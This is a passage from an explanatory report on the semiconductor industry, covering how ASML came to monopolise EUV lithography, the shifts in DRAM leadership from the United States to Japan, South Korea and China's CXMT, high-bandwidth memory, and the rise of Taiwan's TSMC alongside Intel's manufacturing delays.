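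Some of the maintenance depends on rare manual skill. The nozzle that releases the droplets clogs in normal use. According to a passage from the book *Focus: The ASML Way*, quoted in steve.blog (2026), only two people at the company could wind and solder the tiny wires around it, and their manager saw no way to automate the job.

### Japanese images and American laboratories

Kinoshita worked for the Japanese telephone company NTT, which was developing a different method, X-ray proximity lithography. It used no lenses or mirrors to shrink the image, so the details on the mask had to be as small as those on the chip, and NTT could not make good enough masks. Kinoshita proposed using mirrors to shrink the image of a larger mask. When he reported his first pattern in 1986, the audience doubted that anyone could bend X-rays to form an image. The same year, Bell Labs, the research arm of the American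 telephone company AT&T, asked the US government to fund similar work. A reviewer replied that silicon chips would never need details as small as 0.1 micrometres, but Bell Labs printed details of 0.05 micrometres in 1990.

Livermore's researchers, who came from its laser fusion programme, proposed a complete system in 1988. According to *Nat Ceglio*, a recollection published by the Chip History Center, the idea appealed to them because an EUV machine would have its own light source and would use masks and reducing optics, so it could fit into an existing factory. X-ray proximity lithography largely depended on synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that usually only government laboratories built. Potter cites an estimate that IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography by the 1990s. In 1993 the researchers changed the name of their method from "soft X-ray" to EUV lithography,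 partly to dissociate it from X-rays.

The Department of Energy paid for a national EUV programme from 1994 but ended it a few years later in budget cuts. Intel, which had approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, kept the laboratory teams together with temporary funding. In 1997 it founded a consortium called EUV LLC, which other chipmakers joined. The members committed $250 million and paid the full cost of EUV research at the Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. The laboratories drew on technology they had developed for missile defence, spy satellites and the Hubble telescope (Diefendorff 2000, *Extreme Lithography*).

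The members received the rights to the resulting inventions, and the Department of Energy kept free use of them for defence. The members invested even though a SEMATECH panel had ranked EUV only fourth among possible successors to DUV that same year. By the time EUV LLC closed in 2004, it had built the first full prototype.

### ASML joins and Nikon stays out

EUV LLC needed a toolmaker to turn the prototype into a product. SVG, the American company that had taken over Perkin-Elmer's lithography business, was the only established toolmaker among its first members. SVG had about 5% of the market and ASML about 20%. Nikon and Canon were larger, but the consortium's agreement with the Department of Energy required it to benefit American manufacturing, and the government would not allow it to license the two Japanese companies.

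Intel argued for admitting ASML, which joined in 1999 over the objections of some American officials. ASML promised to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the components of its EUV machines from American suppliers and to share the results of a European research programme that it led. In 2001 ASML bought SVG, the last American maker of lithography machines. The price was $1.6 billion, according to *ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy* (Hutcheson, 2025). After a US security review, ASML had to sell SVG's Tinsley business but could keep the rest. VerWey reports that Intel lobbied for the purchase because it did not think SVG could deliver an EUV machine.

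Japan had its own government-funded EUV programme, and its researchers reported a prototype in 2002. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to secure Nikon's commitment to EUV. But Nikon also had its 157 nm project and was working on projecting patterns with electrons, which it gave up in 2005. Canon left EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

Many experts still expected EUV to fail. One keynote speaker predicted in 2005 that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." In 2006 ASML sent prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The Belgian centre, IMEC, let chipmakers try the machine, and TSMC became a partner after seeing it there. In 2010 ASML delivered its first pre-production machine, to Samsung. It cost $120 million, compared with the $15 million to $20 million toolmakers had quoted in 2001.

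By 2012 ASML was running short of money for EUV and asked its largest customers for help. Intel bought 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%. VerWey puts Intel's commitment at $4 billion and the other two at $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer for $2.5 billion, gaining direct control of the work on the light source. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013. The first product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019, 13 years later than the head of ASML's programme had once predicted.

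### Why an American project became a Dutch monopoly

American researchers dominated the early work on EUV. Kinoshita lists about 300 important contributors up to 1996, and VerWey counts about 225 of them in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe. But the first EUV image came from Japan, and the mirrors built on Russian research from the 1970s.

But the United States no longer had a strong company to build the machines. Intel cared more about getting a working machine as soon as possible than about the supplier's nationality. VerWey finds that Intel's choices contributed more than anything else to ASML's position.

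Excluding Nikon and Canon from EUV LLC also helped ASML, though how much is uncertain. Works in Progress argues that if ASML had stayed out of the consortium, the two Japanese companies would probably still dominate a less advanced industry. Membership gave ASML access to research that its rivals lacked. But when the consortium closed, light sources still had less than a tenth of the necessary power, and most of the spending was still to come. By one estimate, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, and the $250 million for EUV LLC was only about 1% of that.

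ASML paid for the later years of EUV development with profits from immersion machines and money from its customers. Nikon faced similar costs after losing much of its market to those machines. *Focus: The ASML Way* similarly concludes that the Japanese engineers were just as capable, but their companies were unwilling to keep spending so much. ASML's lead in immersion therefore probably mattered more than the exclusion in determining who could finish EUV.

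VerWey thinks that trying to keep the technology in the United States by guarding it more closely would have risked slowing the research and would have hurt Intel, which was counting on the result. Governments can help a technology most in its early years, when researchers need money and laboratories, but that is also when it is hardest to protect, because its importance is unclear and the knowledge is already spread across several countries. VerWey considers the decision to let the national laboratories work with EUV LLC the best American policy of the period.

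The former head of EUV LLC later regretted that excluding the Japanese companies had prevented strong competition. But a government may value control as well as speed, and a single supplier is easier to control than two. If Nikon had also succeeded, blocking EUV sales to China would have required Japan's cooperation as well as that of the Netherlands. American officials do not seem to have planned this advantage. VerWey attributes both the exclusion of the Japanese companies and the conditions on ASML to political pressure over the use of taxpayers' money.

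ASML still buys an important part of its EUV supply from the United States: the droplet generator, sensors, and some of the stages and mask-handling equipment. The patents from EUV LLC matter less today. They belonged to companies rather than the government, and most have expired because patents last about 20 years from filing.

American components also give Washington a legal claim over the finished machines, because US export rules can cover foreign products that contain enough American content. VerWey credits the 55% promise with guaranteeing that claim. Works in Progress reports that nobody enforced the promise and that 80% of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to Europe and the Middle East. Washington can still have a claim, because the rules apply at levels of American content well below 55%.

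### What holds the monopoly in 2026

Apart from a Chinese prototype, no other company or country has built a complete EUV machine to compete with ASML's. ASML itself reportedly makes only about 15% of the machine. The company as a whole has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The table, based on VerWey's list, shows some of the suppliers of parts for the EUV machine and of the materials and equipment that chipmakers need to use it.

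| Item | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer (US, owned by ASML); TRUMPF (Germany) |
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany); Berliner Glas (Germany, owned by ASML) |
| Wafer handling | VDL (Netherlands); Berliner Glas |
| Blank masks | AGC, Hoya (Japan) |
| Inspection of blank masks | Lasertec (Japan); KLA (US) |
| Light-sensitive coating | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan); DuPont (US), among others |
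| Machines that apply and develop the coating | Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) |

A rival could buy some of these items from the same companies, but mirrors would be much harder to obtain. Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's EUV machines, and by 2013 the two companies had worked on them for about 20 years. ASML also owns 24.9% of the Zeiss business that makes the optics. A newcomer would probably have to develop a second source of mirrors as well as the machine itself.

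ASML also benefits from the machines it has already installed. Chipmakers took one or two nodes to learn how to use EUV fully, because they had to adjust their masks, coatings and design software to it. They would have to repeat much of that work to use another company's machine, whereas ASML can upgrade the machines they already have. According to ASML (2026), service and upgrades made up €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, and a challenger would have to compete with that spending before it had any sales.

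Customers have some reason to want an alternative to ASML. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) describes a dispute over the price of standard EUV machines. Waiting times are also a problem. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says that ASML expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are trying to secure orders as far ahead as 2030.

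ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With the same k of 0.32, the smallest feature shrinks from 13 nm to 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.55, or about 8 nm. A chipmaker could in principle fit nearly three times as many features into the same area with one exposure. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) counts ten of these machines in operation at four customers and three more on the way. According to ASML (2026), Intel already uses High-NA for some layers of a laptop processor and has put more than a million wafers through the machines, including tests.

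With today's masks, High-NA machines expose only half the usual area at a time, which is a drawback for AI chips because a very large die does not fit into one exposure. Designers must either divide the chip to fit or join two exposures precisely. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports that larger masks should raise productivity by 40%, but not until 2033. The price of more than ¥60 billion per machine had also made TSMC and Samsung hesitate. FACTA's *次の10年もASML「1強」／折れたTSMCとサムスン* (2026) reports that both have now joined Intel and ASML in trying to make High-NA more productive. The customers best able to fund a competitor are therefore helping ASML.

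ASML has limited room to improve resolution by increasing the numerical aperture. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* discusses a possible next step called hyper-NA, which would increase it again. But the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in a vacuum, so at the same k and wavelength this would improve resolution by at most a further factor of 1.8.

Several companies outside China are trying other approaches. Canon introduced a nanoimprint machine in 2023, which presses a patterned stamp into the coating on the wafer and needs no EUV light or mirrors. But contact between the stamp and the wafer can cause damage and contamination, as it did with the contact aligners of the 1960s. Substrate, an American start-up, is reviving the use of X-rays from a particle accelerator. xLight, another American start-up, wants to use an accelerator to supply EUV light to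 ASML's machines, which would make it a supplier to ASML rather than a competitor.

An alternative to EUV would need speed as well as fine resolution to be a serious rival. Chipmakers already use electron beams to draw extremely fine patterns on masks, but Potter reports that a beam needs many tens of hours to cover a wafer that an EUV machine can expose in 16 seconds.

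## Memory chips: from the United States to Japan to South Korea

The United States lost its lead in DRAM at about the same time as its lead in lithography. The Cato Institute reports that American companies selling chips on the open market held all of the US DRAM market in 1975 but only 5% in 1986. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, puts the American share of the world market at 70% in 1978 and 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. South Korea passed Japan in the late 1990s and has led since.

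Later figures come from Tech Monitor for the 1990s, Tom's Hardware's *Micron climbs to second rank in DRAM sales, Samsung increases lead* for 2005 and the Potomac Institute's *Don't Forget About Memory* for 2022. The 2026 figures come from two Korean news reports, Park's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026) and, for China, Park's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). The shares are based on each company's nationality, not the location of its factories.

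| Date | United States | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100% (US market only) | | | |
| 1978 | 70% | Under 30% | | |
| 1986 | 20% | About 75% | | |
| 1990s | | 45% | Gaining quickly on Japan | |
| Early 2005 | | | Over 30% (Samsung alone) | |
| 2022 | Roughly 23% | | Roughly 70% | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | | 67% | 9% |

A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite its contents many times a second. All makers build to the same standards, so customers can swap one company's chip for another's and choose mainly on price and reliability.

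In the 1970s and 1980s, each generation of memory chip held four times as many bits as the one before. The 4K chip (4,096 bits) came out in 1973, the 16K in 1976, the 64K in 1979 and the 256K in 1982. Once a new chip cost no more per bit than the old one, sales of the old one could disappear within months. A company therefore had only a few years to earn back what it had spent on each generation.

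### How Japanese companies took the market

American chipmakers cut investment after the 1974–75 recession and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese companies filled the gap with 16K chips and had 40% of that market by 1979. They kept investing during the 1981–82 recession and moved on to 64K chips, where they had 70% of the market by the end of 1981.

Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese chipmakers spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American ones. Most of the Japanese chipmakers belonged to large electronics groups, which used many of the chips themselves and had close ties to a bank that often owned some of their shares. American law did not allow banks to play that role. Irwin thinks these ties were perhaps Japan's most decisive advantage, because they gave companies easier access to capital and helped them survive downturns. High interest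 rates and a strong dollar also hurt American companies in the early 1980s.

Japanese factories may also have had better yields. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) quotes an earlier estimate that both countries started 16K production in 1978 with yields of about 2%, and that by 1982 Japan had reached 39% and the United States 26%. At those yields, a Japanese wafer held 1.5 times as many working chips, so each chip cost a third less if the wafers cost the same. But the estimate came from fitting a model to market data, not from factory records, and Irwin and Klenow found no sign in their own analysis that Japanese companies had lower costs or learned faster. The evidence on reliability is firmer. In 1981 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers denied it,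 but the industry later accepted that the gap was real.

The VLSI Project of 1976–80, which also helped Nikon and Canon, funded joint research on manufacturing methods but not product development. American chipmakers spent $1.6 billion on new plant and equipment in 1980 alone, several times the project's budget. The American chip industry's trade association estimated total Japanese government aid in 1976–82 at between $507 million and $2 billion, counting tax breaks and other advantages. Some scholars give more weight to NTT, the state telephone company, which passed designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips to Japanese manufacturers at little cost. This could have saved the manufacturers years of work, but they would still have needed money to build factories.

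### The slump of 1985 and the trade agreement

Shipments of personal computers in the United States grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8% in 1985. The memory market shrank by 60%. Most of the cost of a DRAM chip is research and factories that the company has already paid for, so companies have reason to keep producing at almost any price. In a slump, prices therefore collapse while output hardly falls. Tech Monitor reports that American memory producers lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and Japanese producers lost $4 billion.

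The Japanese companies lost more money but stayed in the market. Intel, which had introduced the first commercially successful DRAM in 1970, left in 1985 to concentrate on microprocessors. Fifteen American companies had made 4K chips, but only Texas Instruments and Micron still sold DRAM on the open market after the slump. IBM kept making DRAM for its own computers.

In June 1985 Micron, a small company in Idaho, filed a complaint accusing Japanese companies of dumping 64K memory chips. Under American law, dumping means selling a product below its home-market price or below cost. The Department of Commerce then opened its own case on 256K and later chips, and in March 1986 it announced preliminary duties of 20% to 109%. Japan agreed to a settlement in July, shortly before the final duties were due.

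The agreement had two main parts. The first set price floors in the United States, which the Department of Commerce calculated every quarter for each Japanese company from that company's costs. American chipmakers also wanted Japan to stop dumping in other countries, since otherwise computer makers abroad would get cheaper chips than those in the United States. In the second part, a secret letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market would rise from 8.5% to slightly more than 20% within five years.

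Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to set prices or make companies buy foreign chips. It urged producers to cut output and delayed the export licences of those that refused. At first this did not work well, and the gap between American and Asian prices grew so large that smugglers could make more than $40,000 by driving a car full of chips over the border from Canada or Mexico. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, $135 million of it in response to dumping in other countries and $165 million in response to the lack of progress on market share. Japanese companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely. The United States lifted the dumping tariffs within the year and the market-share tariffs in 1991.

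Irwin and Klenow estimate that from mid-1987 the agreement affected 64K and 256K chips as much as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs would have. For the newer 1M (one-megabit) chip, the equivalent rise was only 6%. But the producers kept the extra revenue from higher prices, whereas a tariff would have sent it to the American government. Japanese producers reportedly made $1.2 billion on 1M chips in 1988. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (1994), Baldwin argues that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, because Japanese companies made about 90% of the memory chips and the floor did not apply to sales in Japan. Japanese computer makers could therefore buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

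The two remaining American producers also gained. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM reportedly brought in up to 60% of Texas Instruments' profit in 1988. But no American company returned to the market. Several chip and computer companies planned a joint producer called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would invest or commit to purchases. Irwin cites a rough calculation that American producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion.

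Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), Irwin attributes this largely to pressure from MITI and a greater American presence in Japan. He doubts that the agreement did much for the American chip industry's overall recovery, and credits the industry's move out of memory instead. Irwin is a critic of such agreements and worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute, but the industry's later record fits his view. By 1993 Intel was the world's largest chipmaker, and the United States had retaken first place in the overall chip market, with 43% to Japan's 40%, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

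### How much experience is worth

Many supporters of the agreement believed that a country that lost DRAM would also lose later generations of chips, because it would lack production experience. Irwin and Klenow tested this with quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 companies' shipments and the average price of each chip. The data cover seven generations, from 4K to 16M, but exclude chips that companies such as IBM made for themselves.

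The companies did not disclose their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares:

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.8%. A company with 18% of the market would have a cost equal to 90% of the price, and one with a very small share would have a cost close to the price. Cost in this formula is the cost of making one more chip, minus the later savings from the experience of making it.

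They then looked at how cost fell with experience. On average, the results come to roughly:

- experience = own past output + 0.3 × other companies' past output
- cost = constant × experience^(−0.32)

Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience (2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.8). Estimates in the main analysis range from 14% to 29% across chip generations. A company learned about 0.3 times as much from a chip made by another company as from one it made itself, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign companies.

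Learning from other companies' production reduces a leader's cost advantage. Suppose one company has made 30% of all the chips of a generation and another has made 10%. If companies learned only from their own production, the leader's costs would be 30% lower than the follower's. If they also learn 30% as much from each chip made by others as from each of their own, the leader's experience is 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 51 and the follower's is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37, so the leader's costs are only about 10% lower.

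Irwin and Klenow also tested whether experience with one generation reduced costs in the next. It had a meaningful effect in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. This fits the turnover in the market, where seven new companies began making 64K chips while five established ones dropped out.

If experience were the only source of advantage, a lead in DRAM would last about one product cycle, or three to five years. A government that subsidised its producers would also be paying for lessons that foreign companies could use. But the study measures only the value of past output, and a leader may also carry other advantages into the next generation, such as research, customers and cash. The result may not hold for other chips either. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that experience carried over between generations throughout for EPROMs, a type of memory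 that keeps its data without power.

Japan led in DRAM for more than 15 years, and South Korea has led for longer. Experience with a single product cannot explain leads that long. The ability to pay for the next factory during a slump explains them better, and it also fits how South Korea took the market.

### South Korea's rise and the end of Japanese DRAM

Samsung entered DRAM in 1983 with a 64K design licensed from Micron, which needed the money. Two other South Korean groups, Hyundai and Goldstar (later LG), also started from foreign designs. The three companies therefore did not have to invent a product, but they still had to learn to manufacture it, and they started just before the industry's worst slump up to then.

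Samsung kept building factories through 1985 and 1986 despite heavy losses, which the other businesses in its family-controlled conglomerate, or chaebol, could cover. The state had long directed cheap bank credit to these conglomerates, and from 1986 it helped pay for a joint project to develop a 4-megabit memory chip. Japanese companies had beaten American ones with similar backing from wealthy parent companies and lenders willing to wait for returns.

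The US-Japan agreement then raised prices just as Samsung had chips to sell. The price floors did not cover South Korean companies, so they could charge slightly less than Japanese ones and still make good profits. Irwin finds that the higher prices accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. The higher prices did not cause that entry, since Samsung had started three years before the agreement.

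Micron sought similar measures against South Korea and filed a complaint in April 1992. The Department of Commerce announced a preliminary duty of 87% on Samsung's chips, but set the final duty at 0.74% after Samsung supplied its cost data. The final duties were 7.19% for Hyundai and 4.97% for Goldstar. By then Samsung was becoming the world's largest DRAM maker, and it was among the first companies to produce the 64M chip.

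A long fall in prices from 1996 forced many producers out. In 1999 the Japanese companies NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses into a new company, Elpida, and Hyundai took over LG's chip business to form what became Hynix. Hynix nearly failed in 2001. Its creditors, including state-owned banks, lent it more money and exchanged debt for shares. In 2003 the United States imposed a 44% duty on Hynix's chips to offset the subsidy.

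Japan also supported Elpida with public money in 2009, but on a smaller scale. Elpida had competitive technology but no profitable parent, and a strong yen raised its costs relative to those of South Korean companies. In February 2012 it filed for bankruptcy with debts of about ¥450 billion. In the same month, SK Telecom completed its purchase of a controlling stake in Hynix, which gave Hynix a rich owner and its present name, SK Hynix.

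Micron, the last American DRAM maker, survived partly by buying competitors when they were cheap. It bought Texas Instruments' memory business in 1998 and Elpida, for about $2.5 billion, in 2013. Trade protection in the 1980s had also helped it survive. Elpida's main factory, in Hiroshima, still makes DRAM, but now for Micron. With so few producers left, it became much harder for another country to take the lead by outspending everyone in a slump. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 94% of DRAM revenue in 2022.

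### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips have revived competition among the three companies. A processor running a large AI model has to read so much data from memory that ordinary DRAM cannot deliver it fast enough. A standard memory module has 64 data lines and, at 6.4 billion bits per second per line, delivers about 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory in volume production, has 2,048 lines and, at 8 billion bits per second per line, delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second, or 40 times as much.

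To build a stack, the manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It grinds the dies until they are thinner than a sheet of paper, then stacks eight, twelve or more of them on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Tiny solder bumps connect the copper in one die to the copper in the next. Stacking lowers yield, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of being good, 89% of stacks work, but if the chance is 97%, only 69% do.

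SK Hynix introduced the first HBM in 2013 with the American chip designer AMD, but Samsung took the lead in the second generation. The market was small, and Samsung reportedly cut back its development team in 2019. SK Hynix kept developing HBM and adopted a different way of joining the layers, melting all the solder bumps in a stack at once and then filling the gaps with a liquid resin that also carries heat away. Samsung laid a film between the dies and pressed the layers together with heat, which becomes harder to do evenly as stacks grow taller.

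SK Hynix began mass production of the third generation, HBM3, in 2022, a few months before the AI boom began, and supplied it for Nvidia's H100. Samsung's HBM3E, the next version, did not pass Nvidia's tests until 2025, long after SK Hynix's. Samsung fell behind in this new way of assembling DRAM chips even though it was the world's largest DRAM maker and had decades of experience.

SK Hynix's lead lasted about four years. Samsung began volume shipments of HBM4 in February 2026, while SK Hynix was struggling with its own version. According to Kwon, SK Hynix's lead over Samsung in HBM revenue shrank from 37 percentage points in the first quarter to 17 in the second. Bernstein's estimate that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter is less certain, because it relies on South Korean export statistics by region rather than company accounts. The same statistics show that Samsung's HBM exports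 in September were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, which suggests that Samsung was selling more of the newest product. UBS forecasts that Samsung will supply 41% of HBM capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, with Micron third.

Falling behind in HBM4 has cost SK Hynix little so far, because the price of the ordinary DRAM it made instead was rising quickly. The company's DRAM sales rose 43% from the previous quarter, to $55.3 billion, according to TrendForce's figures in Park's report on third-quarter revenue. If Bernstein's estimate is right, HBM was only about 14% of that.

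The memory market may also be becoming more stable. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted…* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter and has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers. In earlier decades, newcomers gained ground when established producers could not afford to invest. The leaders now have plenty of money, and contracts may protect them from part of the next fall in prices, although the boom has also made a Chinese competitor rich.

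### CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker. The city of Hefei helped found it in 2016, and a national government fund for the chip industry later became a shareholder. CXMT acquired technology from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers with experience at foreign companies. It began selling chips in 2019. For years it lost money while it expanded, much as Samsung had in the 1980s, but its funding came from local and national government investors rather than a wealthy parent group. Its capacity grew from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to about 200,000 in 2024, according to industry estimates.

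According to Park's report on CXMT, the company's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, after reaching 10% in the second quarter of 2026. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) also reports the 10% figure. Most of CXMT's revenue growth came from higher prices. Its sales grew about sevenfold over the year, but the whole market's sales grew 4.7-fold, and Counterpoint estimates that the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%.

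High prices have changed CXMT's finances more than its market share. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reports a profit of 77.6 billion yuan, about $11 billion, for the first half of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July, and by early August its market value was $545 billion, according to Chen's *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (2026). State support kept CXMT in business until the boom, and it can now pay for much of its expansion itself. A fall in prices would therefore be less likely to force it out of the market than a few years ago.

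CXMT's technology is still behind that of the leading memory makers. The DRAM it was selling in early 2025 was roughly three years behind theirs. Catching up has been easier for a Chinese company in DRAM than in logic chips, partly because DRAM depends less on EUV. Micron made several advanced generations without EUV and adopted it only in 2025. CXMT has reportedly started mass production of LPDDR6, the latest standard for phone memory, so it is now close to the leaders in at least some products. Its costs may still be higher, though, because a company with an older process fits fewer bits on each wafer.

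The gap is wider in HBM. In late 2025 CXMT was reportedly sending customers samples of HBM3 and planning volume production for 2026. SK Hynix had been mass-producing HBM3 since 2022, so CXMT is about four years behind by the milestone measure, and the leaders have since moved to HBM3E and then HBM4. Counterpoint says CXMT's share of DRAM revenue could fall further as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4. CXMT also has to divide its wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM earns it a gross margin of almost 90% in 2026 and doesn't carry the risk of stacking.

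## Advanced logic chips: Taiwan's rise and Intel's loss of the lead

After Intel gave up DRAM in 1985, it built its business on microprocessors, the logic chips that run personal computers and servers. By the 1990s it also led the world in manufacturing them, and it kept that lead until the late 2010s. TSMC, which later overtook Intel, opened in 1987 with an outdated process on a production line leased from the Taiwanese state.

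### Taiwan buys an old process

In 1973 Taiwan's economics minister, Y.S. Sun, merged three state research centres into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). Its main job was to acquire foreign technology and pass it on to local companies. The US National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* traces the plan for a chip industry to talks between Sun and Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. They decided that Taiwan would have to buy the technology from the United States and could recruit Chinese engineers working there.

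ITRI signed a licence with RCA on 5 March 1976, according to Taiwan Today. The ten-year contract covered everything from circuit design and masks to packaging and production management, according to the think tank ISDP (2025). RCA's process produced 7.5-micrometre features, while the best American factories had reached 3 micrometres, so it fitted only about a sixth as many transistors in the same area. Business Next explains that the process was mature and reliable, which suited beginners. Taiwan sent 35 to 40 people to RCA's plant for six to twelve months to learn the process.

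The planners wanted a factory that could sell chips, not just a laboratory. According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers opposed this because they thought the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing and sales to companies. ITRI built the plant anyway and opened it in 1977. The plant's yields were reportedly soon better than RCA's.

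ITRI then turned parts of itself into companies. The RCA plant became United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?*. That year the government also opened a science park at Hsinchu, next to ITRI and two universities, and offered companies cheap land, loans and tax breaks.

### A factory for other companies' designs

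Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, came to Taiwan in 1985 to run ITRI and founded TSMC two years later. The state put up about 48% of the capital, and Philips provided 28% and technology licences. Taiwanese investors supplied the rest, some only after the government pressured them. Intel and Texas Instruments had declined to invest. TSMC's leased production line could make features of 2.5 to 3 micrometres, when leading chipmakers were close to 1.

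TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed, so it had no products of its own to favour. Before TSMC, a designer without a factory had to rent spare capacity from a chipmaker that also sold its own products. That chipmaker would serve its own products first when capacity ran short, and it might also learn from a customer's design and compete with that customer. Intel helped to establish TSMC's reputation. Its engineers inspected TSMC's factory in 1988, found many faults and approved it once TSMC had corrected them, which reassured other customers.

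A start-up could now sell chips without paying for a factory. Bown and Wang (2024) list this separation of design from manufacturing as one of the modern industry's main traits. "Fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, today make up about 90% of chip companies and earn a third of the industry's revenue. TSMC could fill an advanced factory by combining orders from its early customers, none of which could have filled one alone.

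Apple's move from Samsung to TSMC shows how much customers valued a supplier that did not compete with them. Samsung made the processors for the first iPhones while also selling its own phones, and by 2011 the two companies were suing each other. Apple began moving its orders to TSMC in 2014. According to Apple's chief operating officer, TSMC spent $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to prepare. By 2020 Apple provided about a quarter of TSMC's revenue.

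### How Intel fell behind

Before the first iPhone came out in 2007, Apple asked Intel to make its processor. Intel refused because Apple offered less than the chip was forecast to cost. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said the forecast had been wrong and sales were a hundred times what anyone had expected. Intel later tried to enter the phone and tablet market, but lost more than $7 billion on mobile chips in 2013 and 2014 and cancelled its main phone processors in 2016. By then, people were buying about five times as many smartphones as personal computers.

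Losing the phone market did not hurt Intel's manufacturing at first. In 2012 Intel was selling the first chips with FinFETs, transistors in which the current runs through an upright fin so the gate can control it from three sides. TSMC followed with its own version in 2015.

Intel's trouble started with its 10 nm process, which it had planned for 2016. Intel aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors per square millimetre as on its 14 nm process, when the usual step was a doubling. EUV machines were not ready, so Intel had to use immersion DUV and multipatterning.

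An immersion machine can print lines about 80 nm apart in a single exposure, twice its smallest feature of 40 nm. Double patterning splits each line into two, which reduces the spacing to 40 nm, and quadruple patterning splits them again, which reduces it to 20 nm. Intel set its finest wires 36 nm apart, slightly too close for double patterning, so it needed quadruple patterning. TSMC set the finest wires of its 7 nm process 40 nm apart and avoided the extra steps. Yet the two processes had similar density, at roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel and slightly over 90 million for TSMC.

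Intel also switched its finest wires to cobalt and moved some electrical contacts directly above the transistors. Yields were poor, and the causes were hard to find because Intel had changed so much at once. In 2015 Intel postponed the process to 2017. It sold one minor laptop chip in small numbers in 2018 and reached volume production only in 2019.

The delay held up Intel's new products as well, because its designers had tailored them to the 10 nm process. For about five years, Intel kept selling variations of a 2015 design made at 14 nm. Its rival AMD had sold its factories in 2009, so it could order 7 nm processors from TSMC, which it did from 2019. In 2020, Apple started replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own, also made by TSMC.

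Intel's next process used EUV, but it was late too. In July 2020 the company announced that yields were a year behind target. The first product made with it came out in December 2023, four years after TSMC's first EUV-made chips, although Intel had invested the most of the three chipmakers that bought stakes in ASML in 2012.

Node names are not comparable between companies, so the table matches processes by transistor density or type. Dates are for the first products or volume production.

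| Intel process | Roughly comparable TSMC process | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nm, 2012 | 16 nm, 2015 (first FinFETs at each company) | Intel, by 3 years |
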